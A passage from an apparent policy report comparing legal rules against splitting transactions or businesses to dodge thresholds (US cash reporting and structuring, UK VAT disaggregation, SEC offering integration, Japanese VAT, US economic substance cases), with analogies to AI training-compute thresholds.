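Access is an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or learn enough from a list of search results without opening any report. Reports that name more than 50 parties turn up in more searches because they contain so many names. Agencies accessed 52% of them, compared with 2.3% of all reports, although some investigators find these long reports hard to interpret.

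The collection can be useful even with a low access rate, because investigators mostly search it for people they already suspect, and most names in it will never come up. GAO surveyed 327 law enforcement agencies and got replies from 60%. It estimated that 96% had used CTRs since January 2021 and that 91% considered them important. A CTR may identify the person who carried a business's cash to the bank when the bank's other records do not. In tax cases, CTRs have helped identify shops that may have been under-reporting their cash sales.

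Few agencies track the crimes they find through CTRs. The IRS's criminal investigators do, and in fiscal years 2020 to 2022 they opened an average of about 35 cases a year because of CTRs. Financial institutions filed about 18 million CTRs a year around that time, so there was roughly one new IRS case for every half a million reports. This ratio excludes other agencies' cases and cases that began another way but in which a CTR helped.

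The IRS's investigators objected that GAO had undervalued the reports. They said their own analysis of usage supported the present threshold and that raising it would seriously harm their work. The IRS has also publicised high conviction rates in cases that draw on bank reports of all kinds. Investigators do use the data in successful cases, but those cases might have succeeded without it, as federal prosecutors win most of their cases anyway. GAO's survey is better evidence of whether investigators need CTRs because it covered substitutes. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used banks' reports of suspicious transactions instead of CTRs, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

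CTRs may still contribute more than those answers suggest. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them easier to detect by other means. Without CTRs, a criminal would have no reason to split a deposit, and the bank might see nothing suspicious.

### Suspicious activity reports and prosecutions

Banks must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a customer of structuring or many other kinds of crime. GAO found that financial institutions reported structuring on SARs more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, used a narrower count and recorded over 500,000 SARs in 2023 about structuring below the CTR threshold.

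Agencies accessed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on structuring through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. Some of this was repeated access to the same reports, but it still suggests much heavier use than currency transaction reports (CTRs) receive. Investigators learn from a SAR that someone at a bank found a transaction suspicious, but learn from a CTR only that it was large.

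Very few of these reports lead to a conviction for structuring. In July, about three-quarters of the way through fiscal year 2026, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University, which compiles federal enforcement data, listed four convictions that year under section 5324 of the U.S. Code. The Clearinghouse does not explain on that page how it counts cases with several charges, so the full number may be higher. Convictions for structuring are also a poor measure of what SARs achieve, because a SAR may lead investigators to a drug dealer who is then charged only with the drug offence.

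Banks have reason to file too many SARs, since a regulator may penalise them for failing to file a report but is unlikely to object to an unnecessary one. In guidance issued in October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators stated that a transaction near $10,000, or a series of them, does not oblige a bank to file a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade a report. The guidance makes it harder for a regulator to fault a bank that checks a customer's history, as the examiners' manual advises, and decides not to file.

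### A threshold unchanged since 1972

The Treasury set the CTR threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880. The threshold now applies to many ordinary business deposits, which means far more people with lawful cash have deposits large enough to split to avoid a report.

Institutions filed 12.9 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably contributed to the rise, and so did software that spots related transactions better than bank tellers do. If the Treasury had adjusted the threshold for inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65% of the reports in 2023.

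FinCEN's figures imply that filing a currency transaction report (CTR) costs about $3.40, or some $71 million for all the reports of 2023. Some banks and credit unions told GAO that this was reasonable, but others put the cost at between $10 and $81 per report, which would bring the total to as much as $1.7 billion. Part of the work comes from uncertainty about which transactions to add together. One large bank records who makes each cash transaction of $500 or more, in case that person's transactions pass $10,000 by the end of the day, while three others do not collect these details below $10,000. Banks may exempt some business customers from CTRs, but large and regional banks said that using the exemptions cost more than filing the reports.

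A higher threshold would remove useful reports along with useless ones. Agencies accessed 3.4% of the CTRs for more than $50,000 in 2023 and 2.2% of those for less, so the larger reports are only somewhat more likely to be accessed. Most of the reports that agencies accessed were for $20,000 or less, because there are so many of them. An estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and Homeland Security investigators said it could become harder to prove that a suspect knew the threshold.

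GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports, either by raising the threshold or by exempting more customers. Exempting well-established restaurants and petrol stations looks safer than raising the threshold. Agencies access reports about such businesses less often than average, and IRS investigators support exempting those that banks consider low-risk.

The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, despite several attempts to raise it. In March, a House committee approved a bill to do so (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 1799*, 2026). The version its sponsor offered in January would raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years (House Financial Services Committee, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). A Senate bill would also raise it to $30,000 (The Washington Times, 2025), as would a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that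 the trade group America's Credit Unions supported (*Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*).

The Treasury could also act without Congress, since it set the threshold by regulation. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported in July that FinCEN's director had said officials might do so. According to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank had known a customer.

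The five-yearly update in the House bill may matter more in the long run than the increase to $30,000, because the underlying problem is that the threshold is fixed. A compute threshold needs a similar provision because, as computation gets cheaper, a fixed number of FLOP covers more developers, including some with ordinary reasons for training in stages.

FinCEN has lowered the cash reporting threshold for some businesses in one region. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a requirement for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, a category that includes cheque cashers and money transmitters, to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000. A customer of one of these businesses who wants to move $9,000 without a report would now need at least ten transactions instead of one.

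## Adding up related transactions by fixed rules

A bank doesn't need evidence of a customer's purpose to add up their deposits, although a prosecutor needs it to convict someone of structuring. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the current federal rule, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. If a market trader deposits $6,000 at noon because she doesn't like keeping it on her stall, and another $5,000 when she packs up, the bank must report the $11,000 even if she has never heard of the threshold.

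### Cash in one business day

The rule counts cash paid in and cash taken out separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal on the same day do not require a report. It adds up transactions across all of a bank's domestic branches. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day, so if a trader uses the night safe on Friday and Saturday and deposits cash at the counter on Monday, all three deposits count towards Monday.

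The words "by or on behalf of" cover both the person who owns the cash and the person who carries it. FinCEN guidance from 2012, which RegAlert reproduces, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and makes another deposit of $6,000 later that day. If the bank is aware of both deposits, it knows he has deposited $11,000. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper who deposits $6,000 for one shop and $5,000 for another triggers a report, although neither shop's deposit exceeds $10,000.

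The bank has to know about the transactions, though not the reasons for them, and it can be hard to say what a large organisation knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* deals with a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money transmitter and later the same day gave $7,000 to a second agent to wire to the same person. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. The duty falls on the company, so its knowledge should be enough.

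The rule for casinos defines knowledge more explicitly. Under *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a casino counts as knowing whatever any employee learns on the job, including from examining the casino's own books and logs. The bank rule has no such sentence, and a bank that records little about small transactions will notice few connections between them.

### Connected payments to a business

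Section 6050I of the US tax code separately requires car dealers, jewellers and other businesses that receive more than $10,000 in cash to report it on Form 8300. The federal regulation *Returns relating to cash in excess of $10,000* (2014) applies to cash from one transaction or from two or more related ones.

Payments from one buyer to one business within 24 hours always count as related. The Tax Adviser's *Reporting cash receipts over $10,000* describes a person who buys a table for $8,000 in cash one afternoon and returns to the same shop the next morning to buy something else. The shop has to add the two purchases together. According to the IRS's *Form 8300 questions* (2010), which is internal legal advice, payments within the 24 hours are related whether or not the business knows of any connection.

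Payments made more than 24 hours apart are related only if the business knows, or has reason to know, that each is one of a series of connected transactions. If a customer pays $6,000 towards a car on Monday and the remaining $5,000 on Thursday, the dealer has reason to know that the payments are connected. This part of the definition has no fixed number of days. It depends on what the business knew or should have realised, and the customer's reason for paying in two parts still doesn't matter.

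The bank rule and the business rule can give different results for the same $6,000 and $5,000:

| Timing of the two payments | Deposits at one bank | Payments to one business |
|---|---|---|
| Monday at 10 a.m. and at noon | Report, if the bank knows both are by or for one person | Report |
| Monday at 11 a.m. and Tuesday at 10 a.m. | No report | Report, because they are less than 24 hours apart |
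| Saturday and the following Monday | Report, on the same condition, because the Saturday deposit counts as Monday's | Report only if the business knows or has reason to know they are connected |
| Monday and Thursday | No report | Report only if the business knows or has reason to know they are connected |

Only the ban on structuring covers cash deposits that a customer spreads over several days at a bank. A longer counting period would catch these deposits without proof of purpose, but it would also cover much ordinary trade. If banks added up deposits over 30 days, a shop that deposited $400 a day in cash would trigger a report every month.

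### Artificially separated businesses in UK VAT

The United Kingdom tried and then dropped a purpose test for businesses that were split to avoid value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales. A registered business charges its customers VAT, deducts the VAT it has paid on its own purchases and passes the difference to the government. The *Value Added Tax Act 1994, Schedule 1* (1994) requires a business to register once its taxable sales over the past year exceed £90,000, or once it has reason to expect more than that in the next 30 days. A business below the threshold need not charge VAT, which helps most when its customers are members of the public, because they cannot reclaim the tax.

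In the early 1990s, one launderette owner became well known for trading in twelve towns through twelve companies, each with its own trading name and each below the VAT registration threshold. *Separation of business activities* (Warren, 2004), a review by a VAT consultant, calls this a nightmare for Customs, which then collected VAT. The law already let officials direct that such businesses be treated as one, but only if they were satisfied that avoiding registration was one of the main reasons for the separation.

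Parliament repealed that condition on 19 March 1997. *Statement of Practice 4 (1983)* explains why. It is published by HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which now collects VAT, and describes the 1997 law despite its date. Officials had found it difficult to establish what the owners intended, because businesses could offer reasons that seemed legitimate but were secondary to avoiding registration. Splitting therefore remained widespread. The government lost tax, and registered businesses had to compete with split ones that could charge less.

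Since 1997, officials have had to consider how closely the businesses are bound by "financial, economic and organisational links". HMRC's examples of financial links include one business that could not survive without another's support. Businesses have economic links if they serve the same customers, and organisational links if they share managers, employees, premises or equipment. Officials must also show that the separation avoided VAT, meaning that the combined business would have had to register. HMRC's staff manual, *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, states that officials do not have to prove an intention to avoid VAT.

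Warren gives the example of Mr A, who prepares accounts, and Mr B, who completes tax returns in the same office. Each has sales of £40,000, below the threshold of £56,000 at the time. They share computers, a receptionist, a secretary and many clients, and they advertise together. Warren thinks they would struggle to convince a tribunal that they run two businesses, and no one would need to find out why they had set up separately.

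The law also covers splits over time. HMRC's manual describes schemes in which owners set up one company after another, each trading only until its sales approach the threshold. Officials can combine these companies because the statute includes activities that another person carried on "previously". This is the closest match in VAT law to training an AI model in successive stages.

### What happens after a direction

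To combine businesses, officials serve a written direction on each person involved. The law then treats them as a single taxable person from the date of the direction, or a later date stated in it, and each is liable for all the VAT due. Officials can add participants they discover later, so the launderette owner could not have escaped a direction by opening a thirteenth company. Each addition applies from the day the new participant began making sales, but no earlier than the date the first direction took effect.

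A direction does not apply to sales made before it, so the owners of a split business keep whatever they had saved by then. The 1997 changes added no penalties. This is lenient towards people who split a business innocently, but it gives those who split one to avoid tax little reason to stop before they receive a direction.

HMRC can also argue that the supposedly separate businesses were always one business, but this is harder to establish. HMRC's manual says staff must prove it as a matter of fact, and that HMRC has lost such cases because it lacked the information to refute even weak arguments.

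### Motive after 1997

Motive still matters after the motive condition was dropped, because officials have to show that a separation is "artificial". HMRC's statement describes an artificial separation as "a contrived device set up to circumvent the normal VAT registration rules", and it is hard to decide what something was set up to do without considering purpose. Tribunals have also considered purpose. In a case about Skelton Waste Disposal, a son left his father's skip-hire trade to start his own firm, Skelton Mini Skips. Warren reports that the tribunal accepted the two businesses as separate, and that the key point was the son's ambition to trade independently.

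In most of Warren's cases, though, the tribunal relied on whether the two businesses dealt with each other on normal commercial terms, which was easier to check. At the Kings Head pub, the owner's partner ran the catering as her own business. She hired her own staff, paid him for the gas she used and kept her own accounts, and the tribunal accepted the separation. Customs won the Gwyn Hotel case, in which a wife ran the catering and gave her husband nothing for the use of the kitchen except free sandwiches for his customers on Thursday nights.

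This kind of evidence is useful because it comes from accounts and invoices rather than the owners' stated reasons. But it also shows owners how to pass the test. In another of Warren's cases, the couple won mainly because the wife, who ran the bed and breakfast side of the business, paid her husband 35% of her takings as rent. A couple who set out to avoid VAT therefore have a fair chance of succeeding if they keep good books, even if an honest couple who never charge each other for anything may lose.

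The owners' conduct can also reveal their motive. Mrs Ashcroft ran the catering at a pub as a separate business until its sales passed the threshold, and then the couple merged it with the rest of the pub. The tribunal concluded from the merger that they had separated the businesses to avoid VAT.

In some cases, the evidence supports both sides. Ross Martin's *Business splitting to avoid VAT* describes a café and a restaurant that HMRC wanted to combine. They had separate tills, tips and opening hours, and the café's owner, Mr Caton, did not know the names of the restaurant's staff. But they shared a website and part of a kitchen and bought mostly from the same wholesalers, and both alcohol licences were in Mr Caton's name.

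HMRC rules only on existing arrangements, so owners cannot get a ruling on whether a proposed separation would be artificial. HMRC has also withheld its checklist for organisational links from the published manual. This makes it harder to design a scheme around the checklist, but it leaves honest businesses unsure which links HMRC looks for.

### Share offerings and the 30-day gap

US securities law has moved the other way, from a broad judgement towards fixed periods. A company that offers shares or other securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. Many exemptions limit who may buy, how much the company may raise or how it may advertise. A company might therefore divide one offering into several that each seem exempt. The SEC counters this through "integration", treating them as a single offering that may not qualify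 for any exemption.

From 1962, the SEC used a five-factor test (Alston & Bird, 2020). Officials considered whether a company's offerings were part of one financing plan, involved the same class of securities, took place at about the same time, brought in the same kind of payment and served the same general purpose. Purpose meant what the company wanted the money for, not whether it hoped to avoid registration. Skadden's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Exempt Offering Framework* (2020) says that companies could not be sure how the SEC would treat several offerings because there was no bright line or single standard.

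The SEC replaced the test in November 2020 with a revised Rule 152, which took effect on 15 March 2021, according to Locke Lord's *Integration of Private and Public Offerings 2022* (2022). The rule has four safe harbours, which are conditions that guarantee separate treatment. Under the best known, offerings more than 30 days apart generally stay separate, whereas the previous safe harbour required six months. A company that fits no safe harbour can still keep its offerings separate if it can show from the facts that each one is registered or exempt.

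A shorter gap makes repeated offerings easier. Rule 506(b), a widely used exemption, lets a company sell to up to 35 investors who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth, income or expertise. With a 30-day gap between offerings, a company could have sold to 35 such investors about once a month, or about 400 a year. The SEC therefore limited the number to 35 in any 90 days across all of a company's offerings under that exemption, as Proskauer explains. This reduces the yearly total to about 140, still twice as many as the old six-month gap allowed. The 90-day limit is also a fixed aggregation rule, but it adds up investors instead of offerings.

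Rule 152 also has an exception based on purpose. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments Harmonizing the Exempt Offering Framework* explains that a company cannot rely on the rule if its offerings comply technically but form part of "a plan or scheme to evade" registration. Carlton Fields' *SEC Deep-Sixes Offering Integration Test* calls this provision enigmatic, with good reason. A company that waits 31 days because the rule mentions 30 has planned around the rule, but the safe harbour would be worthless if that counted as evasion. The exception must therefore cover worse conduct, but companies have to guess what that conduct is.

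Even so, most companies are better off than they were under the five factors. Miller Nash's *SEC Adopts New Amendments to Exempt Offering Rules* says that companies making publicly advertised private offerings need not worry about integration unless another offering falls within 30 days. The SEC can still act against blatant schemes, but a company that simply needs money twice in one year can plan around the 30-day window.

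### Missed schemes and accidental catches

A fixed rule misses any split that its drafters did not think to count. The UK's VAT reverse charge, an anti-fraud measure, makes the buyer instead of the seller account for the tax on certain goods when a purchase is above a set value. HMRC's *The reverse charge* describes a trader who buys 100 mobile phones at £500 each from one shop, in 100 separate purchases. Because each purchase is below the limit, the trader pays VAT to the shop and reclaims it. The trader then immediately sells all the phones on together, above the limit, and so does not have to pay over any VAT on the sale. The rule misses the £50,000 total because it counts each purchase separately.

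Fixed rules also catch people who were not trying to avoid anything. The potters D. and M. Townsend, a married couple, had to defend their separate businesses before a tribunal, and won. She decorated ready-made pieces and he made studio pottery. Taxation's *A valid separation* (2001) says they had run Iden Pottery together for many years, until their partnership ended in March 1997 for domestic and other reasons. It describes them as financially unsophisticated people whose arrangements had nothing to do with avoiding VAT.

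Rules for adding up transactions can affect innocent people, with very different consequences. If a bank adds up a market trader's innocent deposits, it files one more form and she loses nothing. If HMRC wrongly combines two small businesses, their owners must charge VAT on all their taxable sales or pay for an appeal. A blunt rule is therefore easier to justify when it leads only to a report, and VAT law's requirement that the businesses be artificially separated is worth some of the uncertainty it causes.

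### How firms respond to thresholds

Economists can detect some avoidance by looking for "bunching", an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) linked the VAT and corporation tax records of almost a million UK companies from April 2004 to April 2015, giving them more than 3.4 million observations of annual sales. They sorted the companies into bands £1,000 wide and compared the number in each band near the VAT threshold with a smooth curve fitted to the bands further away. There were clearly more companies just below the threshold than the curve predicted.

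Yet on average 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered for VAT voluntarily. Registration lets a company reclaim the VAT on its purchases, and business customers who are registered can reclaim the VAT it charges them. The companies that bunched most just below the threshold had the opposite incentives, because they sold mainly to the public, spent little on supplies and faced strong competition. Companies evidently weigh what crossing a threshold would cost them, and many see no reason to stay below it.

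Bunching does not show whether a company stayed small by turning customers away, hiding some of its sales or splitting off part of its business. Liu and colleagues found some signs of under-reporting. They consider their estimate of bunching a lower bound, because the sales figures in corporation tax records include exports and other items that do not count towards the VAT threshold. They studied only companies, so their results do not cover couples like the ones in Warren's cases who traded as individuals.

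The best evidence on splitting itself comes from Japan, which introduced a 3% VAT in April 1989. Firms with annual sales of up to 500 million yen, then about $3.3 million, could choose a simplified scheme. Instead of working out how much VAT they had paid on their purchases, they could assume that taxed purchases made up 80% of sales. This produced a hidden subsidy for any firm that bought less than that. With sales of s, and a share v of those sales left after taxed purchases, the firm gained:

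0.03 × s × (v − 0.20)

For an average manufacturer, v was about 0.35. A manufacturer with that v and sales of 500 million yen gained 2.25 million yen a year, or roughly $15,000. A firm with sales of 1 billion yen gained nothing, but if it split into two equal companies, they gained 4.5 million yen between them.

Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of Japanese companies before and after the tax and found a new cluster of companies just below 500 million yen. According to Onji's 2006 working paper, the data came from an annual survey of listed companies and their domestic subsidiaries, covering about 14,800 corporations a year. Onji reweighted the figures to allow for other changes in the economy between 1988 and 1990. The cluster might still have had causes other than splitting, so Onji also examined companies founded when the incentive to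 split was strong and when it was weak. The tax had influenced the founding of 10.7% to 12.7% of the companies set up between July 1988 and March 1991.

Most firms that split did so within a year and a half of the tax taking effect. Some, mainly in smaller groups, split for an annual gain of $10,000 to $25,000 per company. Firms often separated their transport divisions, which could operate fairly independently. Splitting cost the government an estimated 22 billion yen in 1990, about $150 million. This was 3.4% of the revenue it lost through its generous treatment of small businesses, so nearly all of the loss came from firms that had not split to qualify.

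Japan had rules against splitting, but Onji considers them weak. Whether a new company counted as separate from its parent depended on how it had raised its capital, who owned its shares and what it did. A firm could easily adjust the transaction to avoid being combined, and no rule covered sole proprietors. The government later made splitting less attractive by bringing the assumed share of purchases closer to the real figures in each industry. It also cut the threshold to 400 million yen in 1991, 200 million in 1997 and 50 million in 2004. After the last cut, a business with sales of 1 billion yen had to split into about 20 companies to qualify, up from two in 1989.

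## Substance over form and economic substance in tax law

The Japanese firms that split in two followed the wording of the VAT rules, and the government responded by changing the rules. In American income tax cases since 1935, however, courts can refuse a tax benefit even when a transaction satisfies the words of a statute, on the ground that Congress meant those words to apply to something else.

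### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given her the shares directly, she would have received a dividend and owed tax on their full value.

Gregory took a longer route. On 18 September, according to Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering*, United Mortgage formed Averill Corporation. Three days later it transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to Gregory. On 24 September, according to LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, Averill dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to Gregory. She sold them at once for about $133,000. Averill had existed for six days and had done no other business.

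Under the tax law of 1928, shareholders owed no immediate tax on shares they received in a corporate "reorganization". A transfer of assets from one company to another counted as a reorganization if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United Mortgage's transfer to Averill met that definition, so Gregory reported no dividend, only a capital gain of about $76,000 on the sale.

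The tax authorities demanded the tax due on a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals, a specialist tribunal, sided with Gregory, but the Second Circuit reversed its decision in 1934. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the Second Circuit's opinion, was not hostile to tax planning. He wrote that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", a line that judges still quote (vLex, *Gregory v. Helvering*). Klehr's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes another passage, in which Hand said that if Gregory had done what the statute intended, it would not matter that it was all "an elaborate scheme to get rid of income taxes".

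In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hand's decision. The justices agreed that taxpayers may reduce or avoid their taxes by any means the law permits, and they set Gregory's motive aside. She lost because Congress had written the rule for companies that were reorganizing a business, and Averill had no business to reorganize. Averill served only to move shares from United Mortgage to Gregory, its owner. The Court called the plan a "conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

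The careful man in *Isham*, who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques, also acted only to avoid a tax. But each of his cheques paid part of the debt, whereas Averill did nothing that a company normally does. A split is therefore most vulnerable under *Gregory* when one of the pieces has no function of its own. A stage of AI training does have a function, since it improves the developer's model.

### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

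Four months after *Gregory*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster* (usually dated 1936, when it was reported). The Duke paid a gardener £3 a week. He could not deduct a servant's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct yearly payments he was bound by deed to make. He therefore signed a deed promising the gardener £1 18s a week for seven years, in recognition of past service. The Duke's solicitors told the gardener that, if he stayed on, they expected him to accept the remaining £1 2s as his wages.

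The tax authorities argued that the whole £3 was still wages in substance. The Lords rejected this by four votes to one. Unlike wages, the £1 18s was due to the gardener under the deed even if he stopped working for the Duke. Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax.

The House of Lords and the US Supreme Court both accepted that people may plan to pay less tax. They differed over how to treat an arrangement whose documents are genuine but which has no apparent purpose except saving tax. The Lords considered only the legal rights that the deed created, while the American justices asked whether Gregory's steps were the kind of transaction Congress had in mind. Britain has since moved some way towards the American position, partly by statute.

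### Four overlapping doctrines

After *Gregory*, American judges developed several doctrines for looking behind a transaction's form. They often use the names interchangeably, but the underlying questions differ.

| Doctrine | What the court asks | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Substance over form | Does the label match what happened? | An owner calls a payment to her company a loan, but nobody expects the company to repay it |
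| Sham, in the strict sense | Did it happen at all? | Two people sign a loan agreement, but no money changes hands |
| Business purpose | Why did the taxpayer do it? | A company buys an asset only to claim a deduction |
| Economic substance | What changed, apart from the tax? | Money passes through three related companies and returns to the first |

Under the substance-over-form doctrine, courts replace a taxpayer's description of a transaction with a more accurate one. In *Court Holding* (1945), a company negotiated the sale of a building, then distributed the building to its two shareholders, who sold it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court treated the company as the seller and taxed it on the gain.

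Under the economic substance doctrine, courts can deny the tax benefits of a transaction that really took place. In *Knetsch* (1960), a man borrowed $4 million at 3.5% interest to buy savings bonds that earned 2.5%. He paid real interest, but the Supreme Court refused his deduction because the deal offered him nothing of substance beyond the deduction itself. Some judges call this kind of deal a sham too, which blurs the difference between a pointless loan and a fictitious one.

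A deal that brings a tax advantage can still be valid for tax purposes if it also has other reasons behind it. In *Frank Lyon* (1978), banking rules prevented a bank from financing its new headquarters in the usual way, so a company bought the building and leased it back to the bank. The Court accepted the tax deductions because business and regulatory realities had shaped the deal.

### The 2010 test

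By 2010 the federal appeals courts disagreed about how to combine the last two questions in the table. Some required both a real economic effect and a business purpose. Others accepted either, and a third group weighed a range of factors. Congress settled the matter by adding section 7701(o) to the tax code. The U.S. Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) sets out the text, under which a transaction has economic substance only if:

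- it "changes in a meaningful way" the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and
- the taxpayer has "a substantial purpose" for it, apart from federal income tax.

The government therefore wins if the transaction fails either part. The economic effect part is objective, and the purpose part is subjective. The statute allows tax to play a part in the decision, so a company that wants both a factory and the tax deduction for building it can pass.

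Suppose a company invests $10 million for a year, gets back $10.1 million and pays its advisers $400,000. It knows in advance that it will lose $300,000 before tax. But the deal also gives it a $5 million loss on its tax return, which it can set against its other profits. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, that saves $1.05 million and leaves the company $750,000 better off. Nobody would make this deal without the tax saving, and unless the company can point to some other real change in its position, the deal fails both parts of the test.

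The advisers could try to repair the deal by cutting their fee to $50,000, which would give the company a $50,000 profit before tax. But under section 7701(o), an expected profit counts only if it is substantial in relation to the tax benefit, and fees are treated as expenses. Here the profit is less than 5% of the tax saving. Congress did not set a minimum percentage.

### When the doctrine is relevant

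Congress offers some tax credits to encourage investments that would otherwise lose money. For example, an investor might put money into solar equipment that would make a loss without a credit. If a court applied the two-part test to that investor, it would cancel the benefit that Congress had offered.

Section 7701(o) partly deals with this by applying only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". Courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. But no court before 2010 had used the word "relevant" in deciding whether to apply the doctrine, so judges must look for a test that earlier courts never stated.

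The Tax Court addressed the question in *Patel*, and all the participating judges joined the opinion. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. Over four years, the businesses deducted just over $4.5 million in premiums paid to these companies. The businesses also kept their ordinary commercial insurance, which cost between $68,000 and $106,000 a year and covered many of the same risks.

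A tax threshold shaped the premiums. An insurer that collected no more than $1.2 million in premiums a year, later $2.2 million, could choose to pay tax only on its investment income. Patel's assistant emailed his advisers to ask "what the max is that we can pay". When one year's premiums were lower than he had expected, an adviser suggested adding coverage. Much of the money went through a reinsurance pool and back to Patel's insurers.

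The judges held that relevance is a separate question that a court must answer before applying the two-part test. To answer it, they looked for earlier cases about similar transactions and found several on insurance, including one from 1995 in which a company had insured itself through a thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda. The doctrine was therefore relevant, and Patel's arrangement failed both parts of the test. The IRS had accepted the burden of proving that the arrangement lacked economic substance, which was fairly easy to do with the emails as evidence.

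*Patel* guides the Tax Court's later decisions. Judge Lauber had postponed the economic substance issues in another insurance dispute, *Royalty Management*, and returned to them after *Patel* in a ruling that Federal Tax Procedure (2026) discusses. Looking for similar precedents works well for familiar schemes like Patel's, but helps less when a scheme depends on a new law, because no earlier court will have seen one like it.

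### Liberty Global

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) concerned a scheme of that kind. In 2017, Congress allowed American companies to deduct certain dividends from their foreign subsidiaries but imposed a yearly tax on some of the subsidiaries' earnings. A company owed the tax only if it still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year.

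Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, saw that it could take the deduction and avoid the tax. It owned most of a Belgian company, Telenet, and expected a taxable gain of $2.4 billion if it sold its stake to the parent. Its advisers drew up a plan called Project Soy, which went through 16 versions. In the first three steps, the group rearranged companies within Telenet, at one point transferring a subsidiary for $4, which created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth step, on 28 December 2018, it sold the stake. Liberty Global did not own Telenet on the last day of the year, so it claimed it owed no yearly tax on the artificial earnings. But it used those earnings to treat its gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all $2.4 billion.

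The Treasury first tried to stop this with a specific rule, a 2019 regulation that closed the gap retroactively to the start of 2018. Liberty Global paid the tax, then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had not given the public a chance to comment, and the government then relied on the economic substance doctrine instead.

Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because the steps complied with the tax code and included basic choices, such as how to classify a company for tax, that courts normally leave alone. The trial judge disagreed, reasoning "at the risk of tautology" that the doctrine applies when a transaction lacks economic substance. This reading made the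 word "relevant" redundant, and the Tax Court later rejected it in *Patel*.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and neighbouring states, upheld the judgment in April 2026 by two votes to one. Judge Murphy called the dispute over a separate relevance test "a red herring". In his view, the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend, and Liberty Global had not argued that Congress intended this one.

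Murphy also refused to judge the steps one at a time. Section 7701(o) defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. The group had completed Project Soy in four days, and Liberty Global admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three steps if it had not planned the sale. Murphy wrote that if a few ordinary steps could protect a whole scheme, tax advisers would quickly learn to include some. Courts can also combine steps under the separate step-transaction doctrine.

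In her dissent, Judge Eid argued that the doctrine helps courts interpret particular words and does not override the code. In *Gregory* the word was "reorganization", and in *Knetsch* it was "indebtedness". In other cases, courts had to decide whether someone was really an "owner" or had really suffered a "loss". These words refer to economic facts, so a court has to look at the facts. By contrast, a company's choice of tax classification is a matter of form by design and needs no business reason. She thought the majority had handed the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked.

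Eid's approach fits the older cases well, but it would protect schemes that combine several purely formal rules to reach a result none of them was designed to produce. Murphy's approach catches those schemes, but it requires the court to know what Congress intended, which is often less clear than it was here. The disagreement matters for any threshold. If a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a court following Eid's approach might find little to interpret in the number itself, because it is a technical quantity, but the court could still ask what counts as one model.

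Liberty Global asked all the active judges of the Tenth Circuit to rehear the case. They refused in an order of 17 August (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). Three of the 12 judges dissented, and Eid pointed out that her approach was in line with *Patel*. The company could then appeal only to the Supreme Court.

### A penalty without a good-faith defence

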